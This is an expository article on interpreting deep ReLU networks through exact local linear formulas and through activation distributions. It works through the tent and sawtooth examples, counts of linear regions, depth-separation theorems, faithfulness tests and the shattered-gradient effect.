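# Explaining deep neural networks with linear pieces and activation distributions: what holds and what fails as depth grows

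## What does it mean to explain a deep network by linear pieces or by distributions?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of simple arithmetic steps. The input may encode an image, a sentence or a board position, and the output may be a score for each possible label or next word. Training sets the numbers inside the function, sometimes billions of them, by repeated small adjustments, and no engineer decides what any single number is for. Although each step is simple, the behaviour of the whole network is hard to describe, and harder to predict on inputs that nobody has tried.

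Two ways of describing a deep network rest on unusually firm mathematics. The first works for a large class of networks whose functions are made up of linear pieces, and it involves finding which linear formula applies to a given input. The second involves taking a population of inputs and working out how the values inside the network are distributed at each layer. Both work well on networks with a few layers but run into difficulties as the number of layers grows.

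### A network small enough to do by hand

A neuron, the basic unit of the network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called its bias. A fixed activation function turns this total, the pre-activation, into the neuron's output. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight segments that meet at a bend.

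A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers, and signals travel only from input to output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers a signal passes through. Papers count depth in slightly different ways. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes the output step, so a network with d hidden layers has depth d + 1. Giving the number of hidden layers avoids the confusion. *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the study of piecewise linear networks to the 1970s and their place in mainstream deep learning to the arrival of ReLU in 2010.

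Take a network with one input x and one hidden layer of three neurons:

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The input weights are all 1, the biases are 1, 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1, −2 and 1. The graph is tent-shaped. It is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1, and stays at zero.

| Input | Neurons on (1) or off (0) | What the network computes |
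|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| −1 < x ≤ 0 | 1 0 0 | x + 1 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 − x |
| x > 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 |

The middle column gives the activation pattern, the list of which ReLU neurons are on and off for a given input. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero, so the network computes a linear formula plus a constant. A linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs on which the network computes one such formula. The tent has three bends and four linear regions.

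Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent versions of that definition in the literature. Two of them give different counts for the tent. Its flat stretches at either end obey the same formula, so a definition without the word "neighbouring" merges them and gives three regions instead of four. One linear region may also contain several activation patterns, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) switches pattern at zero but computes x everywhere. Such cases need specially chosen weights, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats regions and patterns as the same on the ground that they agree for all weights outside a negligible set.

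With more than one input, each bend becomes a flat boundary and the regions become polyhedra, shapes with flat faces. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) points out that in a network without biases, the regions are cones and the formulas have no constant term.

### Which formula, and what spread

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns the patchwork into a method of explanation called OpenBox. OpenBox runs an input through the network and records the state of every neuron. It then replaces each activation function with the straight segment that applies in that state, and multiplies the layers together. The result is one matrix and one list of constants, which reproduce the network exactly on the whole region around that input, apart from a last step that turns scores into probabilities. For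 the tent at x = 0.3, the pattern is 1 1 0, the formula is 1 − x, and the output is 0.7. Chu and colleagues required an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

The distribution analysis ignores individual inputs. Suppose x comes from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the tent's average output? The usual way to find out is Monte Carlo sampling: run many random inputs and take the mean. But the weights alone settle the matter. The three pre-activations are themselves Gaussian, with means 1, 0 and −1. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU is

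μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ the area to its left. This gives about 1.083, 0.399 and 0.083 for the three neurons. Averages add, so the tent's mean output is the first, minus twice the second, plus the third: 0.369 before rounding errors creep in. Nobody had to run the network.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) trace formulas of this kind back at least to Frey and Hinton in 1999. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.) Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. They stress that the inputs are random, while the weights are those of one particular network.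 Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over weights, so it describes a family of networks rather than any member of it.

### What a second layer does to both

With one hidden layer, the location of every bend is there in the weights. Stargalla and colleagues write the general case as a constant plus a sum of terms a·max(0, w·x + b), one per neuron, and each neuron can bend the function only where its own w·x + b equals zero. Bends can cancel if several neurons share a boundary, but a short sum over those neurons' weights shows whether they do. The distribution side is just as clean. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, so the formula above applies and the average output is exact. (The full shape of the output's distribution is messier, even here.)

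Now feed the tent into one more neuron:

M(x) = ReLU(N(x) − 0.5)

As a function of N(x), this neuron bends once, where N(x) equals 0.5. But the tent crosses that height twice, so as a function of x the neuron bends twice, at −0.5 and 0.5. Neither number is among the second layer's weights, so finding them requires going back through the first layer, region by region. In a deep network, that search runs through every earlier layer, and the number of regions can grow very fast.

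Even in a deep network, the linear formula for a single input is easy to compute. Stargalla and colleagues work through an example with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons each. When the pattern is 110 (first two neurons on, third off) in both layers, the active neurons output x and y in the first layer and y − x and y in the second, and the output weights combine these into −x. The on/off conditions for this pattern hold wherever x is positive and y is larger than x. The difficulty with depth is knowing how far that formula applies and how many others there are.

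Distributions run into trouble sooner. The tent's output is far from Gaussian, since it is exactly zero for 32% of inputs and never exceeds 1. If we treat it as Gaussian anyway, with the correct mean (0.369) and standard deviation (0.343), the same formula gives an average of 0.081 for M. The true value is 0.098, so a single extra layer introduces a 17% error, and a third layer would start from numbers that are already wrong.

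Three neurons make a harsh test, because in a wide layer each pre-activation adds up hundreds of contributions, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian, or bell curve. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from the Gaussian approximation and uses numbers called cumulants to track the leading departures from it.

### Four tests of a description

Both analyses describe a network, so their descriptions need a standard to meet. From here on, an explanation is faithful if it predicts what the network does on stated inputs or under stated changes, within a stated error. These terms must be explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that interpretation always happens at a chosen precision, and by a chosen measure of that precision. Four tests make the standard concrete.

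The simplest test of an explanation is whether it gives the same outputs as the network on a stated range of inputs. The formula 1 − x matches the tent exactly between 0 and 1, but at x = −0.3 it predicts 1.3 and the network outputs 0.7. The explanation therefore has to include the range, because the formula is false without it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) uses the term "behavioural faithfulness" for this agreement between an explanation's outputs and the model's.

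A stricter test is whether the explanation still agrees with the network after someone changes the input or a value inside the network. Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation that scores the parts of an input or a model for relevance is faithful only relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives three interventions on the inside of a small feedforward network: setting a neuron to zero, replacing a group of neurons with a linear map plus a constant, and pasting in a value from a run on another input.

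It is easy to pass the test on inputs and fail this one. Consider a second network, with two hidden layers:

D(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The outputs of the inner neurons add up to the absolute value of x, so D produces the same tent as before, and the three-neuron network N matches it for every x. If we switch off the neuron ReLU(−x), D outputs 1 for every negative input. N has no counterpart to this change at x = −5, because all three of its neurons are already off there and switching any of them off changes nothing. N therefore does not correctly describe how D computes its outputs, even though it predicts them exactly.

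Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out such cases by requiring that an explanation's intermediate values match the model's at each layer. The same failure also occurs in cross-layer transcoders, which are tools already in use. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained stand-in for a network's layers, built from units that are mostly inactive and can write to many later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known workings, these stand-ins could rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues, by contrast, regard depth as an implementation choice, because one can often flatten several layers into fewer or do the opposite. That is a fair objection to matching layer by layer in general, but it has less force when the question is what the layers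 contribute, because a flattened description no longer contains them.

Changing the input can sometimes reveal that a model gets the right answer by the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a stand-in for a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. The training data repeated one point, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and the stand-in developed a unit that switched on at that point and produced the whole output. Suppose such a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), sends the result to all three outputs, and is the only one active nearby. At (1, 1, 1) its output is exactly right. If the third coordinate drops to 0.5, it gives 0.5 for all three outputs, while the true layer gives 1, 1 and 0.5. The stand-in matched the layer's values at the training point but not its slopes. When Olah penalised the mismatch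 in slopes during training, the spurious unit disappeared.

Estimates can also be compared with random sampling by their error for a given amount of computation. Wu and colleagues divide an estimate's squared error by the variance of a single run, so N random runs score exactly 1/N. The Gaussian shortcut for M scores about 1/84, which makes it about as accurate as 84 random runs. That is respectable for one line of arithmetic but poor if accuracy matters. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a similar trade-off for guarantees about tiny transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained to pick the largest of four numbers. Proofs that took less computation guaranteed a lower accuracy for the same models. Checking every possible input took about 2⁴⁷ operations and certified an average accuracy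 of 99.92%. A proof that used some knowledge of the mechanism took 2²⁵, about four million times fewer, and certified 95.31%. A still shorter proof took 2²¹ and certified only 70.2%.

The last consideration is length. A full list of the tent's regions needs eleven numbers (three breakpoints, four slopes and four constants), while the network needs ten, counting an output bias of zero. For larger networks the list is much longer than the network's own description, and Tao and colleagues call the region-by-region form intractable in practice when there are many regions. Gauderis and colleagues add the information needed to correct an explanation's errors to its length, so a short but inaccurate explanation has no advantage. In practice they fix a tolerance for error and look for the simplest explanation within it.

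An explanation can also be short because it only states the answer. "The average is 0.369" is accurate and needs no computation, but it gives no other information about the tent. ARC's *Competing with sampling* addresses this problem in its own standard, which allows an explanation roughly as long as the network's list of weights. Such an explanation could pass a test on one average by containing the answer, so ARC tests it on a question chosen at random from a family of questions. For the tent, we could centre the bell curve of inputs at a random number c instead of at 0. The stored answer is then useless, but the three-neuron calculation still works. The pre-activations have means c + 1, c and c − 1, and the same formula gives the new average exactly.

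## How many linear pieces does depth create?

As a network gains layers, a full list of its linear regions can become vastly longer than a description of the network itself. The longest possible list is much longer than the typical one.

### Twenty neurons, 1,024 pieces

If we squeeze the tent into the interval from 0 to 1, two neurons are enough to draw it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The graph rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. The map's outputs, like its inputs, lie between 0 and 1, so we can feed them into a second copy of the map, and then a third. Each copy adds one hidden layer of two neurons.

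The second copy bends where t(x) = ½, at x = ¼ and x = ¾. With the old bend at x = ½, that makes four pieces, with slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. Every piece covers the full range from 0 to 1, so the next copy splits each one in half and doubles its slope. After k copies the graph is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces, each of width 2⁻ᵏ and slope ±2ᵏ. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer bends at most once per neuron, so it needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce the same graph.

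Each linear piece of the sawtooth has its own activation pattern. The second neuron in each layer is on when the incoming signal is above ½. For x = 0.3, the first six layers receive 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so their second neurons are off, on, on, off, on and off. Ten layers allow 2¹⁰ such sequences, and all of them occur, so the sawtooth has 2¹⁰ pieces.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows that adding a function with p linear pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, but feeding one into the other can give p × q. This is why the number of pieces can multiply with each successive layer, while neurons within a layer only add to it.

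A shallow network with too few neurons cannot closely approximate the sawtooth, even if it doesn't have to match every bend. To show this, Telgarsky took n evenly spaced points and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. With n = 2ᵏ, the k-layer sawtooth labels every point correctly. A function with p pieces can cross the height ½ fewer than 2p times, so it must give long runs of neighbouring points the same label and mislabels at least (n − 4p)/3n of them. A single hidden layer of 127 neurons makes at most 128 pieces, so it mislabels at least a sixth of 1,024 points, whatever its weights.

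A year later, Telgarsky (2016) proved the best-known version of the result in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can match with an average error below 1/64 over the unit interval (or cube). Always answering ½ gives an average error of 1/4 on the sawtooth. The proof bounds how often a network's output can cross ½. For a ReLU network with m neurons in l layers, the bound is 2(2m/l)ˡ, so the number of layers appears in the exponent and the number of neurons only in the base.

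Results of this kind are called depth separations. At k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons, and a network of 20 layers would need more than a million neurons to match it. The result is much weaker at k = 10, where the deep network has 3,012 neurons and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024.

### Which functions need the depth?

The sawtooth has a single input, so *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that depth's advantage comes from composition, not from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It is much less clear how many other functions behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem's value conceptual because it shows that depth can be exponentially more efficient for some explicit functions.

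Those functions are also very steep. The ten-layer sawtooth has slope 1,024, so moving the input by about a thousandth can take the output from one end of its range to the other. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) studies "benign" functions, whose slopes grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs and which a computer can evaluate efficiently. A proof that networks of depth six and polynomial size cannot approximate some benign function would also prove a lower bound for threshold circuits of depth four, which are built from yes/no gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Any such proof would have to get past the "natural proofs" barrier, which rules out a broad family of techniques in complexity theory. Nobody has shown that benign functions don't need great depth, but proving that they do looks very hard.

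Telgarsky also proved a limit on what a fixed network layout can fit. When there are enough points relative to the layout's number of weights and layers, every choice of weights misclassifies at least a quarter of them for most random labellings. The sawtooth can match 1,024 labels because they alternate, but it can set far fewer than 1,024 labels independently.

### Folding a sheet of paper

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer draws a straight line across the plane. Forty lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 pieces. In general, one hidden layer of n neurons with n₀ inputs makes at most

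C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) treats each layer as a fold to work out how many regions a deep network can make, such as one with the same 40 neurons in four layers of ten. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (|x|, |y|) folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of each other. Whatever a later layer does to the folded sheet then applies to all four quadrants, just as one cut through folded paper leaves several holes.

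Ten neurons can do better than that. Five of them can fold the first coordinate five times and the other five can fold the second, which stacks a 5-by-5 grid of squares into one. Three such layers stack 25³ = 15,625 squares. The last layer draws ten lines across the stack, cutting it into up to 56 pieces, and unfolding gives 15,625 × 56 = 875,000 regions. For L layers of equal width n, the same construction guarantees that some choice of weights reaches at least

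⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, n₀)]

regions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The count grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with width.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) raised the lower bound and reduced the upper bound on the maximum number of pieces. For the four-layer example, its improved folding raises the lower bound to about 2.6 million, and its upper bound is 56⁴, or about 9.8 million. For networks with one input and at least three neurons in each layer, the paper gives the exact maximum, which is the product of (width + 1) over all layers. Ten layers of three neurons can therefore make 4¹⁰ pieces, just over a million, while a single layer of 30 can make 31.

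Their upper bound also accounts for the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off, which the folding picture leaves out. Suppose a network has four inputs and two layers of two neurons. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the second layer receives two varying numbers and can cut the region into four. Where only one is on, the second layer receives one varying number and can make at most three pieces. Where both are off, it receives a constant and cannot divide the region. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 regions, while four neurons in a single layer can make 16.

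Serra and colleagues proved more generally that when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can make more regions than the same neurons split into equal layers. As the number of layers grows, the deep network's maximum shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the single layer's. A narrow early layer lowers the maximum especially sharply, because later layers cannot recover the lost dimensions. Small networks that take images as input typically have more inputs than neurons. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input, 22 neurons in one layer can make 4,194,304 regions, but two layers of 11 can make at most 2,449,868. Even with ideal weights, the exponential growth result applies only to networks with more neurons than inputs.

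### Most weights do not fold

The weights are usually far from ideal. If we halve the output weights of every tent layer, from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2, the first layer's peak falls from 1 to ½. Later layers then never receive an input above ½, so the second neuron in each of those layers never turns on. The network still has ten layers and 20 neurons, but it has two pieces instead of 1,024.

Halving is a large change, but even slight changes to the weights of a repeated map can produce very different behaviour. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) points this out and looks for general conditions under which composition creates exponentially many oscillations. Montúfar and colleagues had noted that a small enough change to the weights preserves every region, since each region has some volume. Networks with huge region counts therefore occupy a non-zero share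 of all possible weights. But they allowed that this share may be very small, and when the pieces are a thousandth wide, the change may have to be very small too.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They then worked out that when all the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions along any line segment through the input space is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. The growth rate does not depend on how those neurons are divided into layers.

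Their argument applies to one neuron at a time. A neuron creates a boundary wherever its pre-activation crosses zero. With sensible random weights, the pre-activation changes at a moderate rate along the line, so it cannot swing across its full range many times. A bias drawn from a broad range therefore usually produces only a few crossings, and each neuron adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whatever its depth. In the sawtooth, by contrast, the last layer's signal swings across its full range 512 times, and the bias is set so that every swing produces a crossing.

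*On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2024) makes the condition more precise. The first layer maps a path through the input space to a new path, possibly longer or shorter, and the next layer adds bends in proportion to the new path's length. The tent map turns the unit interval into a path from 0 to 1 and back, which has length 2, and each further layer doubles the length again, to 4, then 8. At one bend per unit of length, ten layers add 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 bends, the same number as in the sawtooth.

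For random layers, let λ be a limit on the average number of bends that one neuron adds per unit of length, W the width, L the number of layers, and D a limit on how much a layer stretches a path on average. Goujon and colleagues show that the average number of bends per unit of the original path is at most

λW(1 + D + D² + … + Dᴸ⁻¹)

If D is 1, the bound is λWL, so depth and width affect it equally. If D is below 1, the sum levels off as layers are added. The bound grows exponentially with depth only if D is above 1. ReLU networks are usually initialized with random weights whose variance is 2 divided by the number of incoming connections. In these networks, adding layers typically doesn't change the average path length, so the bound doesn't grow exponentially at the start of training.

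Training could change this, and the mathematical results are weaker for trained networks. Goujon and colleagues assume that the layers are independent, which they acknowledge is no longer true once training starts. Hanin and Rolnick's formula covers more general distributions of weights, but applying it requires knowing how training changes the slopes and biases.

Hanin and Rolnick counted the linear regions in fully connected networks before and during training on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks reached 95–98% test accuracy. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the untrained networks had about one region per neuron. This number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed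 roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. A two-dimensional slice through the input space of a network with three layers of 64 neurons had about 40,000 regions, which is close to the square of the number of neurons rather than exponential in depth.

### Exact counts in 2026

A line or a slice might miss structure in the full input space. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, count every region inside a box. Their method starts from one region, finds which neurons' boundaries cross it, and steps over those boundaries to neighbouring regions until none remain. It then repeats this inside each region for the next layer. Each step requires solving small optimisation problems, and exact counting is provably hard in general, so the full counts cover only networks with two to five inputs.

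Wei and colleagues conclude that depth significantly boosts a network's capacity. At 16 neurons per layer and three inputs, for example, their trained networks had 1,077 regions with two layers, 3,505 with three and 10,524 with four. But they held the width fixed, so every extra layer also brought extra neurons. Their tables include three ways of arranging the same 64 neurons, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

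| Arrangement of 64 neurons | Regions, 3 inputs | Regions, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 2 layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 4 layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

With three inputs, the shallowest network has the most regions, and with four inputs, the network of intermediate depth does. There is only one count per setting, so I would not read much into the order. With the number of neurons fixed, depth brought no dramatic gain, much as the theory of random networks would suggest. Folding could in principle give the four-layer network with three inputs more than a billion regions.

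The growth rate supports the same conclusion. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that the total number of regions scales like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Doubling the neurons should then multiply the count by 8 with three inputs and by 16 with four. When Wei and colleagues went from two layers to four with three inputs, the count rose by a factor of 9.8 at width 16 and 8.3 at width 32, both slightly above 8. With four inputs, it rose by factors of 13.7 and 8.9, both below 16.

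The number of regions also depends on architecture and training time. A residual connection adds the input of a layer, or in this case of a whole block, to its output. Wei and colleagues trained networks with and without these connections on "two moons", a toy problem of separating two interlocking crescents of points. With four residual connections, the network had 5,658 regions after 100 passes through the data and 21,263 after 5,000. The same network without the connections had 7,026 after 5,000 passes.

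That rise conflicts less with the stable counts on MNIST than it seems to. Two moons has two inputs, and if the number of regions in a plane grows as the square of the number along a line, a 3.8-fold increase in the plane corresponds to slightly less than a doubling along a line. Wei and colleagues also trained for far longer, on only 200 points. Neither experiment provides much evidence about how counts change in large modern networks.

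Another weakness of counting linear regions over a whole box is that empty parts of the input space get the same weight as parts where data lie. Patel and Montúfar (2025), cited by Wei and colleagues, instead use local complexity, which measures the density of linear regions over the input distribution. They relate this density to the representations a network learns and to how optimisation proceeds. Local complexity is more useful for explanation because it bears on how far one linear formula is likely to hold around a realistic input.

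### What a count leaves out

The maximum number of regions measures capacity, or how intricate a function the layout could express with the right weights, rather than how much there is to explain. Telgarsky gives an example that starts with any curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that is its own mirror image. Applying this curve to the output of the ten-layer sawtooth produces 1,024 shrunken copies of it side by side. The copies can only change together, because changing one means changing the original curve. A region-by-region list of this function would be very long, but "fold ten times, then apply the curve" describes it completely and is also how the network computes it.

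So the networks with the most regions can be among the easiest to explain, if we know about the folds. Montúfar and colleagues call this repetition a form of rigidity and suggest it may help deep networks generalise to new inputs. A random network has far fewer regions for its size, but we have no reason to expect them to repeat, so the shorter list of regions may be harder to compress.

The count also doesn't measure how much neighbouring pieces differ. With one extra neuron per layer to carry x forward, a network can output x plus a millionth of the ten-layer sawtooth. It has 1,024 regions, with slopes alternating between about 1.001 and 0.999, yet the single formula "output = x" is never wrong by more than a millionth. The sawtooth itself has the same regions, but no single linear formula approximates it with an average error much below 1/4. Explaining a network to within a stated error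 therefore requires knowing the size of the bends as well as their number.

A large count also doesn't mean that a network has learned its task. Serra and colleagues trained networks with 22 neurons in two layers on MNIST and counted all their linear regions within the range of valid pixel values. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, they saw early signs that the count correlated with accuracy. When one layer was very narrow, a network could still get many regions from the other layer but classify badly because the narrow layer discarded information.

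A network whose linear pieces are hard to list can still be easy to analyse through distributions. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then so is t(x), because t stretches each half of the interval evenly over the whole range. The same holds after every further layer, so the sawtooth's average output is exactly ½ at any depth, even though the number of pieces doubles with each layer.

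## What does the exact linear formula at one input reveal, and does it get worse with depth?

A given input lies in just one linear region, however many the network has, and that region's formula can be computed directly from the weights at any depth. But in deep networks, the formula may hold only for tiny changes to the input and may be very different from the formula in a neighboring region.

### Multiplying through the masks

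Write W₁ for the matrix of weights into the first hidden layer and b₁ for its biases, so the pre-activations for an input x are W₁x + b₁. For one particular input, applying ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by a mask D₁, a square matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. Repeating this for a second hidden layer gives the output

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

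With the masks fixed, this is ordinary matrix arithmetic. Everything that multiplies x collects into

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

and the remaining terms are constants. A is the local linear map. Each extra layer adds one weight matrix and one mask to the product, and Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write out the general version for any number of layers.

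Take a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

- First-layer pre-activations: x₁ + 2x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂
- Second-layer pre-activations: h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ + 1 and −h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, where the h's are the first layer's outputs
- Output: 3k₁ + 5k₂, where the k's are the second layer's outputs

At the input (2, 1), the first layer's pre-activations are 4, −1 and 1, so its pattern is 101. The second layer's are 3 and −3, so its pattern is 10, and the network outputs 9.

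We get the formula by starting from the output weights (3, 5) and working backwards. The second layer's mask turns them into (3, 0). Multiplying by the second layer's weights gives (3, 3, −6), and the first layer's mask removes the middle entry. The first layer's weights then give 3·(1, 2) − 6·(1, −1) = (−3, 12). The bias of 1 contributes a constant of 3. Near (2, 1), the network therefore computes −3x₁ + 12x₂ + 3, which equals 9 at (2, 1).

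The slopes (−3, 12) are the network's gradient at that point. Training software already computes gradients by working backwards through the layers, so finding the slopes for one output takes only a little more work than running the network.

We can also work out how far the formula reaches. Inside the region, every neuron's pre-activation is itself a linear formula in x. For the second layer these are −x₁ + 4x₂ + 1, which has to stay positive, and −3x₂, which must not. Together with the first layer's conditions, they give the region where x₂ is at least 0 and x₁ lies between x₂ and 4x₂ + 1. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all neurons, of

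|pre-activation| ÷ length of that pre-activation's list of slopes.

Here the smallest value is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the formula is exact for any change smaller than that. At (6, 1), well outside the region, the formula gives −3, but the network outputs 0.

### From one formula to all of them

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small greyscale images. The networks had two hidden layers, with eight and two neurons. An image plot of the slopes for boots against bags highlighted the boot's ankle and heel. Chu and colleagues also used the slopes of the boundary conditions to explain why an image belongs to its region.

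Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input. On the coats and pullovers, LIME's formula often missed the network's prediction by a wide margin, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox matches the prediction by construction, so a fairer test is to set the pixels each method weights most highly to zero and measure how much the prediction changes. The pixels OpenBox chose changed the predictions more, on average, than the same number chosen by LIME. OpenBox was also more consistent, giving about half of the test images exactly the same formula as their nearest neighbour.

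That consistency depends on inputs sharing regions, which becomes rarer in larger networks. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toolkit that collects the formulas a network uses on its training data, and applied it to networks with up to four hidden layers of 40 neurons. One of these networks predicted credit risk from 35 features. Its training set of roughly 7,900 applicants fell into 7,423 regions, so nearly every applicant had their own formula. 98.2% of the regions contained either a single applicant or applicants who all had the same outcome.

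Many of those formulas were nearly identical. Sudjianto and colleagues grouped neighbouring regions with similar slopes and fitted one linear model to each group. For the credit data a single group was enough, so ordinary logistic regression could replace the network. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models averaged 1.55 groups and ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 80.5% of the time, against 80.0% for the original networks. Merging hurt performance on tasks that needed a curved boundary, such as a toy problem of separating two concentric circles, where the same score dropped from 91.7% to 87.2%.

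*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) converts the network into a decision tree to describe it completely. Each neuron becomes a yes/no question about the input, and each path ends in a linear formula. A network with N ReLU neurons could have 2ᴺ paths, but many of them require conditions that no input can satisfy together. In ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2), for example, the outer neuron can never be off, because its pre-activation is at least 2. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such paths, and they can be deleted without changing the function.

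Schlüter converted 3,000 networks into trees, using six datasets and networks with two to four layers of 5 to 20 neurons. Contradictory paths became more common with depth, so the worst-case estimate of the tree's size becomes more exaggerated as networks get deeper. The tree still grows very quickly, and Schlüter expects that larger networks may need simplifications that change the function. Unlike a single local formula, a finished tree makes it possible to check properties of the whole input space, such as whether a decision ever depends on a protected characteristic.

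### How far the formula reaches

The distance to the nearest boundary is a minimum over all neurons, so adding neurons without changing the existing ones can shorten it but never lengthen it. At the rate Hanin and Rolnick measured in their digit classifiers, the linear formula at an input to a 1,000-neuron network is exact for changes of roughly 0.001. That rate depends on the number of neurons, not on how they are arranged in layers, so this evidence suggests that depth shrinks the region where the formula is exact only because deeper networks usually have more neurons. The sawtooth network is an exception, specially built so that every layer halves the width of the linear pieces.

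Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured how often neurons deep in an untrained network switch on and off across a row of inputs. This depended heavily on batch normalisation, a common step that recentres and rescales each neuron's pre-activations over a batch of inputs. In a 50-layer network without it, most neurons in the last layers were either on for every input or off for every input, so they added no boundaries. With it, most were on for about half the inputs and switched so often that long runs in one state disappeared. Residual connections brought back a mixture of long and short runs.

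### When neighbouring formulas have nothing in common

A region's small size would hardly matter if the neighboring region had a similar formula, as in the credit example. Balduzzi and colleagues found that this similarity can disappear as networks get deeper.

In their simplest experiment, Balduzzi and colleagues took random networks with a single input number and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, increasing the input switches neurons one at a time, and each switch changes the slope by one small weight. The slope therefore resembles a random walk, and neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes at inputs only 0.016 apart resembled white noise, a sequence of unrelated random numbers. They call this loss of similarity between neighbouring slopes shattering.

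They also derived a rate for it. The slope of a deep network is a sum over paths. A path picks one neuron from each layer, and if all of its neurons are on, it contributes the product of the weights along the way. If the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the slopes at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are on for both.

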